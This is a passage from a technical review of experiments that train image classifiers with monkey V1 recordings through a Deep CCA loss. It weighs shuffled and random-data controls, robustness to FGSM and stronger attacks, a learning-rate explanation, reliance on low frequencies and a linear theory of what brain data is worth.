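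Pirlot and colleagues tuned the encoders separately from the classifier and kept the settings that gave a high correlation. These settings give very little protection against overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, has a rate of 0.0001 in the encoders, so it switches off one of the 1,024 units about once every ten stimuli. The penalty on large weights has a coefficient of only 0.00001.

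Pirlot and colleagues took the classifier's learning rate of 0.01, batch size of 128 and dropout rate of 0.5 from Federer and colleagues. The two classifiers may still differ slightly, because Federer and colleagues applied dropout to three fully connected layers at the end of the network, whereas Pirlot and colleagues describe a single final layer.

The joint loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DCCA}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DCCA}} = -\frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \rho_i$$

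where the ρᵢ are the canonical correlations and the second term is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, averaged over the batch. Setting λ to 1 would remove the labels altogether. Pirlot and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with five random starts for each value.

They also attached the loss to ResNet-50, a much deeper classifier, at a layer that had scored as especially brain-like on the Brain-Score benchmark. They used three random starts, 200 epochs and values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5, because they expected the deeper network to have brain-like representations already.

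Pirlot and colleagues describe λ as the proportion of the total loss that comes from the brain data. Pirlot justifies this in the thesis by saying that both losses range from 0 to 1. But the brain loss lies between −1 and 0, and cross-entropy has no upper limit. A classifier that gives each of 100 classes the same probability has a cross-entropy of ln 100, or about 4.6. With λ at 0.5, the classification term therefore starts at about 2.3, while the brain term cannot exceed 0.5 in magnitude. λ would have to be about 0.82 for the largest possible brain term to equal the initial classification term.

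Equal loss values would not mean equal influence on training either, because training follows the gradients of the losses. The brain loss reaches its largest magnitude, at −1, when all the correlations are perfect, but its gradient there is zero. It is therefore safer to treat λ as a setting without a natural unit. Raising λ gives the brain loss more weight and also shrinks the classification gradient, which is multiplied by 1 − λ.

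### How the encoders can absorb the loss

The brain loss is meant to change the V1 block, but most of the weights it can adjust are in the encoders. The counts below assume the published layer sizes, images of 32 by 32 pixels and 100 classes:

| Part | Weights | Changed by |
|---|---|---|
| V1 block | 9,472 | Both losses |
| Rest of the classifier | 1.6 million | Classification loss |
| Encoder for the network view | 6.3 million | Brain loss |
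| Encoder for the brain view | 2.9 million | Brain loss |

The entire brain view contains only 764,800 numbers, so its encoder has nearly four weights for each. With this many weights, the two encoders could memorize all 956 stimuli, even with random filters in the V1 block. The brain loss could then reach its minimum without any change to the classifier.

By then the gradient would have become small too. If the classification loss later changed the V1 block and broke the match, the encoders could adjust again to restore it.

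Pirlot and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and the weight counts alone don't prove that it happened. Backpropagation updates the V1 block and the encoders together, so the brain loss still changes the filters somewhat, particularly early on, when the encoders fit poorly. A small change to one filter also alters its activations across the whole image, so the V1 block can respond faster than one would expect from its few weights. Accuracy did change when they added the brain loss, but the factor 1 − λ also changed the classifier's training.

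Comparing the correlations on training and held-out stimuli would help settle the matter, but neither the preprint nor the thesis reports them. Pirlot acknowledges in the thesis that 956 images are too few for a machine-learning algorithm.

### Linear and frozen encoders

Replacing each encoder with a linear map would reduce the brain side from 2.9 million weights to about 8,000. He and colleagues found that linear CCA doesn't collapse during long training as Deep CCA does. But a linear map wouldn't by itself prevent memorization here. The V1 block produces 4,096 activations for an image of 32 by 32 pixels, which is more than the 956 stimuli. If these activations are linearly independent across the stimuli, a weighted sum of them can reproduce any pattern over the stimuli. Even on the brain side, a weighted sum of 800 components can match a random pattern with a correlation of about 0.92.

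Linear encoders would still be slower to memorize, since fitting an arbitrary pattern exactly usually requires directions in which the activations hardly vary, and gradient descent learns those late. Reducing both views to a few components first would be more effective. With 50 components per view, two unrelated views of 956 stimuli would reach a canonical correlation of only about 0.45. The correlation would go much higher only if the V1 block and the recordings shared some signal. However, linear encoders would miss relationships like the squared responses of complex cells, and the reduction might remove weak signals.

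Freezing the encoders would leave the V1 block as the only part that can raise the correlation, but the result would depend on when they were frozen. Pirlot and colleagues trained the encoders before attaching them to the classifier, which helped modestly at best, but they didn't freeze them afterwards. If they had, and the correlation was already close to 1, the brain loss would mainly have kept the V1 block near its starting point, even if its filters were still random when the encoders were trained.

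A better arrangement might be to freeze only the brain encoder, after choosing outputs that are reliable across presentations, and to keep a small linear encoder on the network side. The brain outputs would then be fixed targets, so training couldn't reduce the loss by moving them towards the classifier.

*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (Ying, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much a network and the mapping attached to it each contribute to predicting brain responses. Ying and colleagues predicted fMRI responses to television episodes and films from the activations of Qwen3-Omni, a large model that processes video, sound and text. An earlier method kept the same model frozen and trained a readout with 1.1 billion weights, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.310 with the responses to unseen episodes. Ying and colleagues trained a linear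 readout together with small adapters inside the model, 61 million weights in total, and reached 0.322.

Adapting the model also helped less when the readout was more powerful. The adapters raised the correlation from 0.287 to 0.322 with a linear readout, and from 0.307 to 0.327 with a readout that could select from many more of the model's activations. This fits the idea that a better mapping leaves less for the network to change, although the second readout had more information and hardly any more weights. Because the aim was to predict the brain, not to improve recognition, the results don't show which arrangement would make a better classifier.

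Ying and colleagues also tested whether the model itself had changed in a useful way. They trained the adapters on three people, froze them, and fitted only a new readout for a fourth person. Predictions for the fourth person kept 97% of the improvement seen in people included in the adapter training. A similar test on the monkey data could train the V1 block on two of the animals, freeze it, and fit new encoders to part of the third animal's recordings. If the correlation on the remaining stimuli was higher than with an ordinary V1 block, the loss had improved the V1 block and not only the encoders.

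## Results with real, shuffled and random brain data

Training with the monkey recordings raised CORnet-Z's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about five percentage points, but training with random numbers instead raised it almost as much. Pirlot and colleagues concluded that the details of the brain's responses matter for robustness to adversarial perturbations, but their controls support this conclusion only weakly.

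### Accuracy with the real recordings

In the thesis, Pirlot reports averages over five training runs from different random starts. Without the brain loss, the classifier labelled 47.38% of the test images correctly. With the real recordings, it reached 52.61% at λ = 0.75 and 51.99% at λ = 0.5. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so the best gain, 5.23 points, is equivalent to 523 more images labelled correctly. Small values of λ helped only a little. With the largest value, 0.9, accuracy was below the baseline after 100 epochs but still rising.

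In the preprint, Pirlot and colleagues report a different optimum, with 52.3% at λ = 0.5 compared with 47.4% without the brain loss. They describe the result at 0.75 as very close, but their supplement gives 0.75 as the best value. The thesis and the preprint describe different preprocessing of the recordings, which may explain the discrepancy, but so may chance variation between runs. The two best results differ by 0.3 points, which is small next to a gain of five points but about as large as the difference between real and shuffled recordings.

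Pirlot and colleagues also seem to have chosen λ using the same images on which they report accuracy. This favours the brain loss slightly, because they could choose from five settings for it and had only one for the baseline. That advantage is too small to explain a gain of five points.

The gain appeared late in training. The baseline levelled off after about 40 epochs, while the networks with the brain loss improved by about another five points. At λ = 0.75, accuracy was still rising when training ended, so longer training might have increased the gain. Using the brain loss throughout training worked better than using it only at the start, in the middle or at the end.

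For comparison, the best accuracy with the earlier similarity-matrix method was 49.5%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Federer and colleagues applied their loss for only the first ten epochs. However, they got a similar improvement when they applied it for all 100.

ResNet-50, the stronger classifier, gained much less than CORnet-Z. Over three runs, its mean accuracy rose from 68.14% to 68.54% at λ = 0.01 and 68.61% at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.25 and 0.5, accuracy fell below the baseline. The best gain, 0.47 points, removed 1.5% of its errors, compared with 10% for CORnet-Z. Unlike CORnet-Z, ResNet-50 did best when the brain loss stopped after the first 10 of 200 epochs. Pirlot and colleagues report no controls with shuffled or random data for ResNet-50, so its small gain may be unrelated to the content of the monkey brain data.

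### Shuffled responses and random numbers

To find out how much of CORnet-Z's gain depended on the recordings, Pirlot repeated the training with three kinds of substitute data. The first, a shuffled control, assigned the real responses to the wrong images, which kept each neuron's distribution of responses but removed any relation to the picture. The second consisted of normally distributed random numbers with the mean and spread of each recording session. The third was standard normal noise, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which matched the recordings only in dataset size. Pirlot processed all three in the same way as the real data, and λ = 0.75 was the best setting for each.

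The last column of the table can be calculated from the first two. It gives the share of errors that are near misses, where the wrong label belongs to the same super-class as the right one. CIFAR-100 has 20 super-classes of five classes each.

| Data in the brain view | Accuracy | Super-class accuracy | Near misses among errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no brain loss) | 47.38% | 59.33% | 22.7% |
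| Real recordings | 52.61% | 64.61% | 25.3% |
| Shuffled responses | 52.34% | 63.50% | 23.4% |
| Random, V1 mean and spread | 52.31% | 64.19% | 24.9% |
| Standard normal noise | 52.26% | 64.11% | 24.8% |

Standard normal noise produced 4.88 points of the 5.23-point gain in accuracy, or about 93%. That leaves at most 0.35 points for anything specific to the recordings.

Five runs are too few to tell whether the 0.27-point difference between real and shuffled recordings is due to chance. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of 0.19 points, and the observed difference would be only 1.4 standard errors. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 20 runs with each kind of data. The five-point gain over the baseline would be more than 25 standard errors.

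Pirlot and colleagues note that accuracy falls as the data become less brain-like. But the three controls (shuffled responses and two kinds of random numbers) differ by at most 0.08 percentage points, or eight test images. Their order also changes for super-class accuracy, where the shuffled responses come last.

The two kinds of random data were almost the same. Each session had a single mean and a single spread, and principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean. The two datasets then differ only in the scale of each session, which the first layer of the encoder can largely undo. Both should therefore give similar results, which can't be used to determine whether V1's statistics matter.

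The controls in the two studies gave conflicting results. Federer and colleagues, who used similarity matrices, found that shuffled recordings worked nearly as well as real ones, but random numbers did worse, especially when their mean differed from V1's. They concluded that the statistics of the recordings mattered more than the response to each image. Pirlot and colleagues describe their result as consistent with this, but with Deep CCA, all the substitutes for real recordings did about equally well.

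The similarity measure may explain part of the disagreement. Federer and colleagues drew one set of random vectors with V1's mean of 0.495 and standard deviation of 0.582, and another with the same standard deviation but a mean of 5. The typical cosine similarity between two long random vectors is

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. This is about 0.42 for the first set and 0.99 for the second, so the second set taught the classifier to treat all images as nearly identical. Deep CCA has no such sensitivity to the mean.

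### Super-class accuracy and near misses

Super-class accuracy rose by 5.28 points with the real recordings, 4.78 with standard normal noise and 4.17 with the shuffled responses. Noise therefore again gave about nine tenths of the gain seen with the real recordings. The preprint reports a similar rise, from 59% to 64.5%.

Super-class accuracy counts near misses as well as correct answers, so it can rise simply because ordinary accuracy does. Pirlot and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign of more reasonable mistakes, but the number of near misses barely changed, from 11.95% of all test images without the brain loss to 12.00% with the real recordings. Near misses make up a larger share of the remaining errors because worse mistakes fell from 40.67% of the images to 35.39%.

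The larger share of near misses is still an improvement. A classifier that picked its wrong labels at random would pick one from the right super-class only 4% of the time. With real recordings the share is 25.3% in the table and 25.46% according to Pirlot, either way only about half a point higher than with noise. Federer and colleagues found no such advantage for real recordings over shuffled ones, with near misses making up 23.9% of the errors in both cases.

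These measurements don't show whether the classifier became more like a brain. Pirlot and colleagues didn't measure how closely the trained V1 block matched the monkeys' V1 on held-out stimuli, and they report no Brain-Score results for the trained networks. If the real recordings made the V1 block more brain-like and the noise did not, the nearly equal accuracies would suggest that resemblance to the brain contributes little to recognition. If neither changed the resemblance, the experiment didn't test its effect.

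### Robustness to a one-step attack

Pirlot and colleagues tested robustness with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker knows all the classifier's weights and computes how the classification loss would change with each pixel of an image *x*. The attack then moves every pixel by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})$$

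The attacks had strengths ε of up to 0.8. Networks trained with the brain loss resisted weak and moderate attacks better than the baseline did. Part of this advantage came from their higher accuracy on unaltered images, which was about five percentage points above the baseline's.

The network trained on real brain recordings was more robust than the one trained on shuffled recordings, though both had similar accuracy on ordinary images. From this comparison, Pirlot and colleagues inferred that the brain's detailed representations, and not only their statistical properties, "provide some protection from adversarial attack".

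That comparison used λ = 0.5 for the real recordings and λ = 0.75 for the shuffled ones. In the thesis, λ = 0.75 protected best against weak attacks and λ = 0.5 against stronger ones, with real data and with every substitute. Some of the difference between the two networks may therefore come from the different λ values.

The thesis also compares all the datasets at λ = 0.75. Pirlot says they performed very similarly up to a strength of 0.2, with the real recordings slightly ahead. Above that, the networks trained on random numbers were more robust than the one trained on real recordings. The exact crossover is unclear because the thesis gives 0.2 in the text and about 0.4 in a caption, while the preprint's supplement gives "2.5", probably a misprint for 0.25.

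Noise protected the networks more than real recordings did against the stronger attacks, which should not happen if the protection came from detailed brain responses. Shuffled responses protected less than noise against these attacks, so real recordings may have outperformed shuffled ones because mismatched responses do harm, rather than because correctly matched ones help. The small lead of real recordings at low attack strengths fits the authors' interpretation, but they show the results only as curves and don't report a test of whether the lead exceeds the variation between runs.

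### What a stronger attack would check

Accuracy under FGSM is an upper bound on a network's true robustness, because another attack with the same limit on pixel changes may succeed on images where FGSM fails. A brain loss could therefore raise this accuracy just by making the classifier harder for FGSM to attack, without making it more robust to other attacks.

Curvature can cause this. FGSM takes a single full-length step based on the slope at the original image. Suppose that changing a pixel by *d* changes the loss by 0.1*d* − *d*². The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM with a strength of 0.1 raises the pixel by 0.1, which leaves the loss unchanged. The loss peaks at a change of 0.05, which an attack can find by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the slope after each one.

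Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack of this kind. After each step, it moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD can fail. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. In one published CIFAR-10 classifier, almost all the gradient's entries were zero, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

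Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the classifier's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect it. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

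In tests on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that proposed defences, AutoAttack measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the drop was more than ten percentage points. Many of those papers had already used PGD, which is stronger than FGSM.

Pirlot and colleagues' supplement includes results for stronger attacks, but these are still one-step FGSM attacks, with larger values of ε. The strengths are also unusually high if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common. The smallest nonzero strength, 0.1, would be about three times the 0.031 that Croce and Hein used in their CIFAR-10 demonstration. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could get more than 1% of the images right. Any higher accuracy at 0.5 or above would mean only that FGSM had failed to find a successful attack.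 The supplement shows networks with the brain loss ahead of the baseline up to a strength of 0.75, but their lead would not be evidence of robustness, at least from 0.5 upwards.

### Follow-ups but no replication

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the Deep CCA experiment. Several later papers refer to it without repeating it, including the fMRI study by Ying and colleagues and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). In their 2024 survey, Mineault and colleagues list the robustness gains from four studies that trained classifiers with brain data, but do not include the Deep CCA experiment.

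Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) tested a related loss in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness*. They trained classifiers based on ResNet-50 to label photographs and also predict people's electroencephalography (EEG), the electrical activity measured by electrodes on the scalp. They cite Pirlot and colleagues, but describe FGSM as quite weak and used multi-step attacks instead. Across 720 training runs (24 network variants, ten people and three random starts), the networks that predicted EEG better also tended to gain more robustness, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61.

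Shuffled and random EEG also improved robustness, but less than real EEG did. Guo and colleagues report this comparison for the variant that was most robust with real EEG, which favors the real data. The result is still better evidence that real brain data can improve robustness than an FGSM test would be, but they call the gains modest.

*Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) revisited a method that trains a classifier to match similarity matrices from a model of mouse V1. Those similarities correlated at 0.83 with simple similarities between the images' pixels. Classifiers trained to match the pixel similarities, rounded to −1, 0 or 1, resisted random noise and two kinds of attack about as well as those trained with the mouse data. Neither version protected against a third attack, SimBA. Unlike Pirlot's random numbers, pixel similarities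 contain information about the images, so the result doesn't show that arbitrary targets would have worked.

The closest follow-up is about movement. Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, call the Deep CCA experiment a "direct precursor". They trained networks to move a simulated arm to a target and added a CCA loss that compared the networks' internal states with recordings from the motor cortex of three reaching monkeys. They used two architectures, a Transformer and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which updates its internal state at each time step, and 100 random starts for each setting. The table gives the median squared error on the trained targets, in square millimetres, so lower is better:

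| Network and monkey | No CCA loss | Real recordings | Shuffled | Gaussian noise | Hand movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, monkey 1 | 58.4 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 54.9 | 38.6 |
| GRU, monkey 2 | 60.7 | 26.8 | 50.1 | 53.0 | 38.6 |
| GRU, monkey 3 | 55.6 | 48.4 | 59.1 | 56.6 | 46.6 |
| Transformer, monkey 1 | 24.3 | 12.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 | 9.8 |
| Transformer, monkey 2 | 31.4 | 8.6 | 28.5 | 18.5 | 15.8 |
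| Transformer, monkey 3 | 28.2 | 15.9 | 30.1 | 23.0 | 16.8 |

Real recordings beat shuffled ones and noise in every row. Noise never produced more than 57% of the improvement from real recordings, far below the 93% in Pirlot's experiment, and in two rows the error was larger with noise than without the CCA loss. These results show that a correlation loss can benefit from correctly matched recordings.

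Differences in design may help explain the contrast. Kapitonova and Ball used linear CCA with fixed targets and no encoder networks, so only the network that controlled the arm could change to raise the correlation. Their monkeys performed much the same task as the networks, whereas Pirlot's were anaesthetized and saw images unrelated to the classification task. Kapitonova and Ball also kept only the directions of brain activity that predicted the hand's position and velocity.

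The targets in the last column came only from the recorded hand movements, so that column shows how much of the benefit was available without brain data. Over 18 comparisons, which also included targets held out from training, the brain recordings gave the lowest error ten times and the hand movements eight times.

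## Why uninformative data can help almost as much

Random numbers contain no information about the monkeys' brains, so CORnet-Z's gain from them must come from something that every version of the experiment shared. All versions used the same 956 images, encoders and joint loss. Pirlot and colleagues did not settle what causes the effect. An arbitrary target may act as a regularizer, or the joint loss may slow training. Robustness may also come from relying on coarse image features, which a network can learn to do without brain data.

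### Regularization by an arbitrary target

The network encoder has to tell the images apart to match its ten uncorrelated outputs to random numbers, and part of the gradient from this matching reaches the V1 block. This could favour filters that respond differently to different images, whatever the target is. The V1 block also processes 956 images from outside CIFAR-100, which may keep its filters from specializing too much in the training photographs.

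Some evidence supports the first mechanism. In their experiments with similarity matrices, Federer and colleagues found that the activations of the V1 block varied more across images when they gave the brain data more weight. But more variance doesn't always help, because variance kept rising at weights so high that accuracy fell.

Shuffled responses gave the lowest super-class accuracy of the three controls. In the thesis, Pirlot suggests that they may conflict with the representations the classifier is forming, whereas random numbers are closer to noise and don't disrupt them. But random numbers are assigned to images just as arbitrarily, so it isn't clear why they would conflict less.

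Two further controls would separate the effect of the images from that of the targets. One would pair random targets with CIFAR-100 photographs instead of the monkey stimuli. If the gain remained, the extra images would be unnecessary. The other would drop the second view and only penalize correlations among the network encoder's outputs. If that worked as well, the gain would not require a target.

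### A lower learning rate

The later blocks of the classifier learn only from the classification loss, which the joint loss multiplies by 1 − λ. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each of their weights *w* therefore changes by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,(1-\lambda)\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$$

With η at 0.01 and λ at 0.75, these layers, which contain more than 99% of the classifier's weights, learn exactly as they would at a rate of 0.0025 without the factor. No published experiment has tested whether this explains the gain. The argument here is based on the loss formula and the training settings.

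A lower learning rate can improve accuracy because gradients from small batches are noisy. Suppose the loss near its minimum is ½*aw*², where *w* is a weight's distance from the minimum, and the gradient noise has variance *s*². At learning rate η, the weight keeps fluctuating around the minimum with a variance of about η*s*²/(2*a*), so cutting the rate to a quarter reduces the variance by the same factor. A lower rate doesn't always improve accuracy, since high rates sometimes lead to solutions that generalize better.

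The training curves largely fit this explanation. As a rough rule, progress depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The baseline levelled off after about 40 epochs, which gives the following predictions for the other values of λ:

| λ | Learning rate of later layers | Predicted epochs to level off | Observed within 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 40 | Levelled off first |
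| 0.1 | 0.009 | 44 | Levelled off second |
| 0.25 | 0.0075 | 53 | Levelled off third |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 80 | Levelled off fourth |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 160 | Still rising |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 400 | Still rising |

The factor 1 − λ also does not depend on which data is used for the brain view. This would explain why Pirlot found the same pattern across λ for the real recordings and all three substitutes.

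Other observations fit the slower-learning explanation less well. Lowering the learning rate late in training usually helps, but adding the brain loss only at the end worked less well than using it throughout. Pirlot and colleagues also write that networks with λ of 0.5 or more were ahead of the baseline very early on, which slower learning would not produce. But in the next sentence they write that accuracy at high values of λ starts below the baseline and overtakes it later, which slower learning would produce.

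Everything depends on the optimizer. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, uses the step

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

where *m̂* is a running average of the gradient, *v̂* is a running average of its square and ε is a tiny constant. Multiplying the loss by 0.25 multiplies both *m̂* and √*v̂* by 0.25, so the factor cancels and the later layers learn at the usual rate.

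Pirlot and colleagues probably used plain gradient descent, though they don't name the optimizer. They say they used the same settings as Federer and colleagues, whose default was plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate. Pirlot and colleagues' baseline accuracy of 47.4% is also closer to the 46.5% that Federer and colleagues got with plain gradient descent than to the 49.2% they got with Adam.

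In the same figures, switching to Adam raised accuracy by 2.7 points without any brain data, about half of the gain that Pirlot and colleagues attribute to their regularizer. It also reduced the benefit of brain data in Federer and colleagues' experiment from 3.2 points to 0.9. Their loss doesn't scale down the classification term, so a lower learning rate can't explain their gain, but a brain loss helps less when the baseline is better trained.

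The small gain for ResNet-50 supports the same conclusion. Pirlot and colleagues trained this network on randomly flipped and rotated images and lowered the learning rate in steps from 0.1 to 0.0008. The best values of λ, 0.01 and 0.1, also reduced the classification gradient by only 1% and 10%, respectively.

The missing control is the scaled classification loss on its own. A second run could keep the joint loss, with random numbers in the brain view, but raise the learning rate of the later layers fourfold to cancel the factor. Under plain gradient descent, the two explanations predict opposite results:

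| Training run at λ = 0.75 | If an arbitrary target regularizes | If the lower rate helps |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss × 0.25, no brain loss | About 47% | About 52% |
| Joint loss with noise, later layers at four times the rate | About 52% | About 47% |

Results in between would mean both contribute. The first run needs no brain data or encoders, so it would take fewer resources than any published control.

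### Reliance on low spatial frequencies

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, offer an explanation for robustness based on spatial frequency, which describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, while high frequencies carry fine texture and detail. Adversarial perturbations of ordinary networks consist mostly of high frequencies, so a network that relies on low frequencies should be harder to fool.

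They examined two networks from earlier work, one trained to match similarities derived from mouse V1 and one trained to predict the responses of monkey V1. Both resisted strong attacks better than their baselines. The average change needed to fool the mouse-trained network was 3.09/255 of the brightness range, compared with 1.34/255 for its baseline. For the monkey-trained network it was 2.64/255, compared with 1.93/255 for its baseline.

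To measure which frequencies the networks relied on, Li and colleagues made hybrid images that combined the frequencies below a cut-off from one picture with the frequencies above it from a picture of another class. As the cut-off rises, the hybrid contains more of the first picture, and at some point the network becomes more likely to choose that picture's label. A lower switching point means greater reliance on low frequencies. The mouse-trained network switched at 0.371 of the highest frequency the pixels can represent, and its baseline switched at 0.528. The difference was smaller with monkey data, where the trained network switched at 0.376 and its baseline at 0.426.

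The difference between the species fits the frequencies their V1 neurons prefer. A typical mouse V1 neuron prefers patterns with about 2.7 cycles across the images used in the experiment, while a typical monkey V1 neuron prefers about 16.3. Li and colleagues suspect that monkey V1 also encodes other robust features. If so, low frequencies are only part of the explanation for the data that Pirlot and colleagues used.

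Networks can prefer low frequencies without being trained on brain recordings. Publicly available networks trained to resist attacks or image corruptions also showed this preference. Li and colleagues also trained a network behind a fixed layer that blurs each image with a Gaussian 1.5 pixels wide, and it was about as robust as these more elaborate models. This is better evidence that the preference improves robustness than a correlation across networks, because the blur directly removes high frequencies. But too much blur lowered accuracy on corrupted images, and frequency explained the differences between networks less well on the larger photographs of ImageNet.

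Low frequencies probably don't explain CORnet-Z's five-point accuracy gain, since both brain-trained networks were slightly less accurate than their baselines on clean images. They might explain some of its robustness, even when the targets are random. Natural images vary most at low frequencies, and gradient descent tends to learn high-variance directions first, so an encoder trained to tell images apart could push the V1 block towards low frequencies whatever the target. Pirlot and colleagues report no frequency analysis, but running the hybrid-image test on their noise-trained networks would be a simple way to check.

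Attias and colleagues rebuilt the mouse-based loss using pixel similarities and found the same preference for low frequencies. Their loss replaces similarities above 0.8 with 1, those below −0.8 with −1 and the rest with 0, so training pulls the representations of nearly identical images together and makes those of most other pairs perpendicular. The network therefore learns to treat very similar images as small perturbations of one another. Without the rounding to 1, −1 or 0, pixel similarities helped against random noise and one attack, but not against FGSM perturbations made for another network.

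The method meaningfully improved robustness with only 100 images in the similarity loss. It also worked when those images came from the classification dataset, so the network didn't need extra ones. Most of the effect was in the early layers. These results concern robustness under a similarity loss, so they don't show that Deep CCA could improve accuracy just as well without extra images.

### What brain data is worth in a linear model

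Lewis and colleagues derive how much uninformative data should help in a simple case. They replace the classifier with linear regression and the brain with a noisy linear system. An input *x* has *d*ₓ independent Gaussian entries. It determines the label *y* for the task, as well as a smaller set of *d*_ℓ brain features ℓ, which the recordings *r* measure with noise:

$$y = \beta^\top x + \text{noise}, \qquad \ell = A^\top x + \text{noise}, \qquad r = H^\top \ell + \text{noise}$$

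The vector β contains the correct weights for the task. The recorded brain features respond only to some directions of the input, those spanned by the columns of *A*. If the task depends on other directions too, the brain and the task are misaligned. The misalignment *m* is the length of the part of β that lies outside the brain's directions:

$$m = \lVert (I - P_A)\,\beta \rVert$$

where *P_A* projects onto those directions. When *m* is 0, the recorded features contain everything the task needs. When *m* equals the length of β, they contain nothing it needs.

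Training has two stages. The first uses *n_B* brain samples, each an input paired with its recorded response, to learn which directions the brain responds to. The second fits *n_T* labelled examples and penalizes any part of the solution outside those directions. As with a brain-data loss, the finished model needs only the inputs.

The exchange rate ρ is the number of labelled examples that one brain sample can replace. Lewis and colleagues define it by

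$$\text{error}(n_B, n_T) = \text{error}(0,\; n_T + \rho\, n_B)$$

For many labelled examples, and leaving out terms that vanish as the datasets grow, they find

$$\rho = \frac{d_x - d_\ell}{d_x} \cdot \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n_B\, m^2/(d_x - d_\ell) + \delta}$$

Here σ*y*² is the variance of the label noise, and δ reflects how hard it is to learn the task's features from the recordings. Noisy labels make brain data more valuable, and noisy recordings make it less valuable. The number of brain samples is in the denominator, so each additional sample is worth less than the one before. The total value, ρ*n_B*, approaches a ceiling:

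$$v^\infty = \frac{\sigma_y^2\,(d_x - d_\ell)^2}{d_x\, m^2}$$

A short calculation gives the same ceiling. Suppose the brain's directions are known exactly, and let *k* = *d*ₓ − *d*_ℓ be the number of directions that the brain ignores. Ordinary regression has an error of *V* = *k*σ*y*²/*n_T* in these directions. Shrinking the estimated weights there by a fraction *s* changes the error to

$$(1-s)^2\, V + s^2 m^2$$

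The first term is the remaining noise, and the second is the error added by shrinking weights that the task needs. The best choice, *s* = *V*/(*V* + *m*²), lowers the error by *V*²/(*V* + *m*²), which is close to *V*²/*m*² when there are many labelled examples. Adding *v* labelled examples to ordinary regression would lower the error by about *d*ₓσ*y*²*v*/*n_T*². Setting the two reductions equal and solving for *v* gives the ceiling.

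Lewis and colleagues' main example has 4,096 input dimensions, as in an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and 410 brain features. If β has length 1 and the label noise has variance 1, the ceilings are:

| Misalignment *m* | Share of β's squared length outside the brain's directions | Ceiling in labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 1,330,000 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 83,000 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13,300 |
| 1 | 100% | 3,300 |

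Reaching the ceiling of 1.3 million requires recorded features that capture nearly everything the task needs. The ceiling is also fixed, so it matters less as the labelled dataset grows. At the ceiling, a model trained with brain data and 10 million labelled examples would need about 12% fewer labels than an equally good model trained without brain data, but only 1.3% fewer with 100 million.

Even fully misaligned data gives a small gain, as the last row shows. As long as *V* is positive, the best shrinkage *s* is above zero and lowers the error, even if the brain's directions are useless for the task. The gain comes from restraining noisy weights, as in any ridge regression. By the same calculation, ordinary ridge regression on all 4,096 directions would help as much as 4,096 labelled examples, which is more than the fully misaligned recordings do. The comparison model in the theory has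 no regularization, so any regularizer looks useful next to it. A fairer test of brain data would use a baseline with a well-tuned regularizer.

Standard normal noise gave 93% of the benefit of real data for CORnet-Z's accuracy. In this theory, that could happen only if the real recordings contributed little beyond generic shrinkage, perhaps because V1 features are poorly aligned with CIFAR-100 or because 956 images are too few to learn them. The learning-rate explanation doesn't need shrinkage towards any target.

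### The value of what the brain ignores

The penalty affects only directions that the recorded brain features do not respond to. Lewis and colleagues find that, in the limit of large samples, brain data has no value for test inputs that vary only along directions the brain responds to. For inputs that vary only along directions it does not respond to, the data's value exceeds the ordinary ceiling by a factor of *d*ₓ/(*d*ₓ − *d*_ℓ), or about 1.1 in the example.

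Labelled examples can already teach a model how to use the informative directions. Recordings help by identifying thousands of other directions whose weights should be small. Without recordings, the model would need many labels to learn this. Li and colleagues used the same idea in their blurred network, but chose the directions to ignore by hand.

It also suggests when brain data should improve robustness. If test images contain more of the variation that the brain ignores, such as fine noise, a model that has learned to ignore it should gain more than on ordinary images. This gain isn't guaranteed under attack, because if test inputs vary mostly along a direction that the brain ignores but the task needs, the penalty hurts performance and the exchange rate can become negative.

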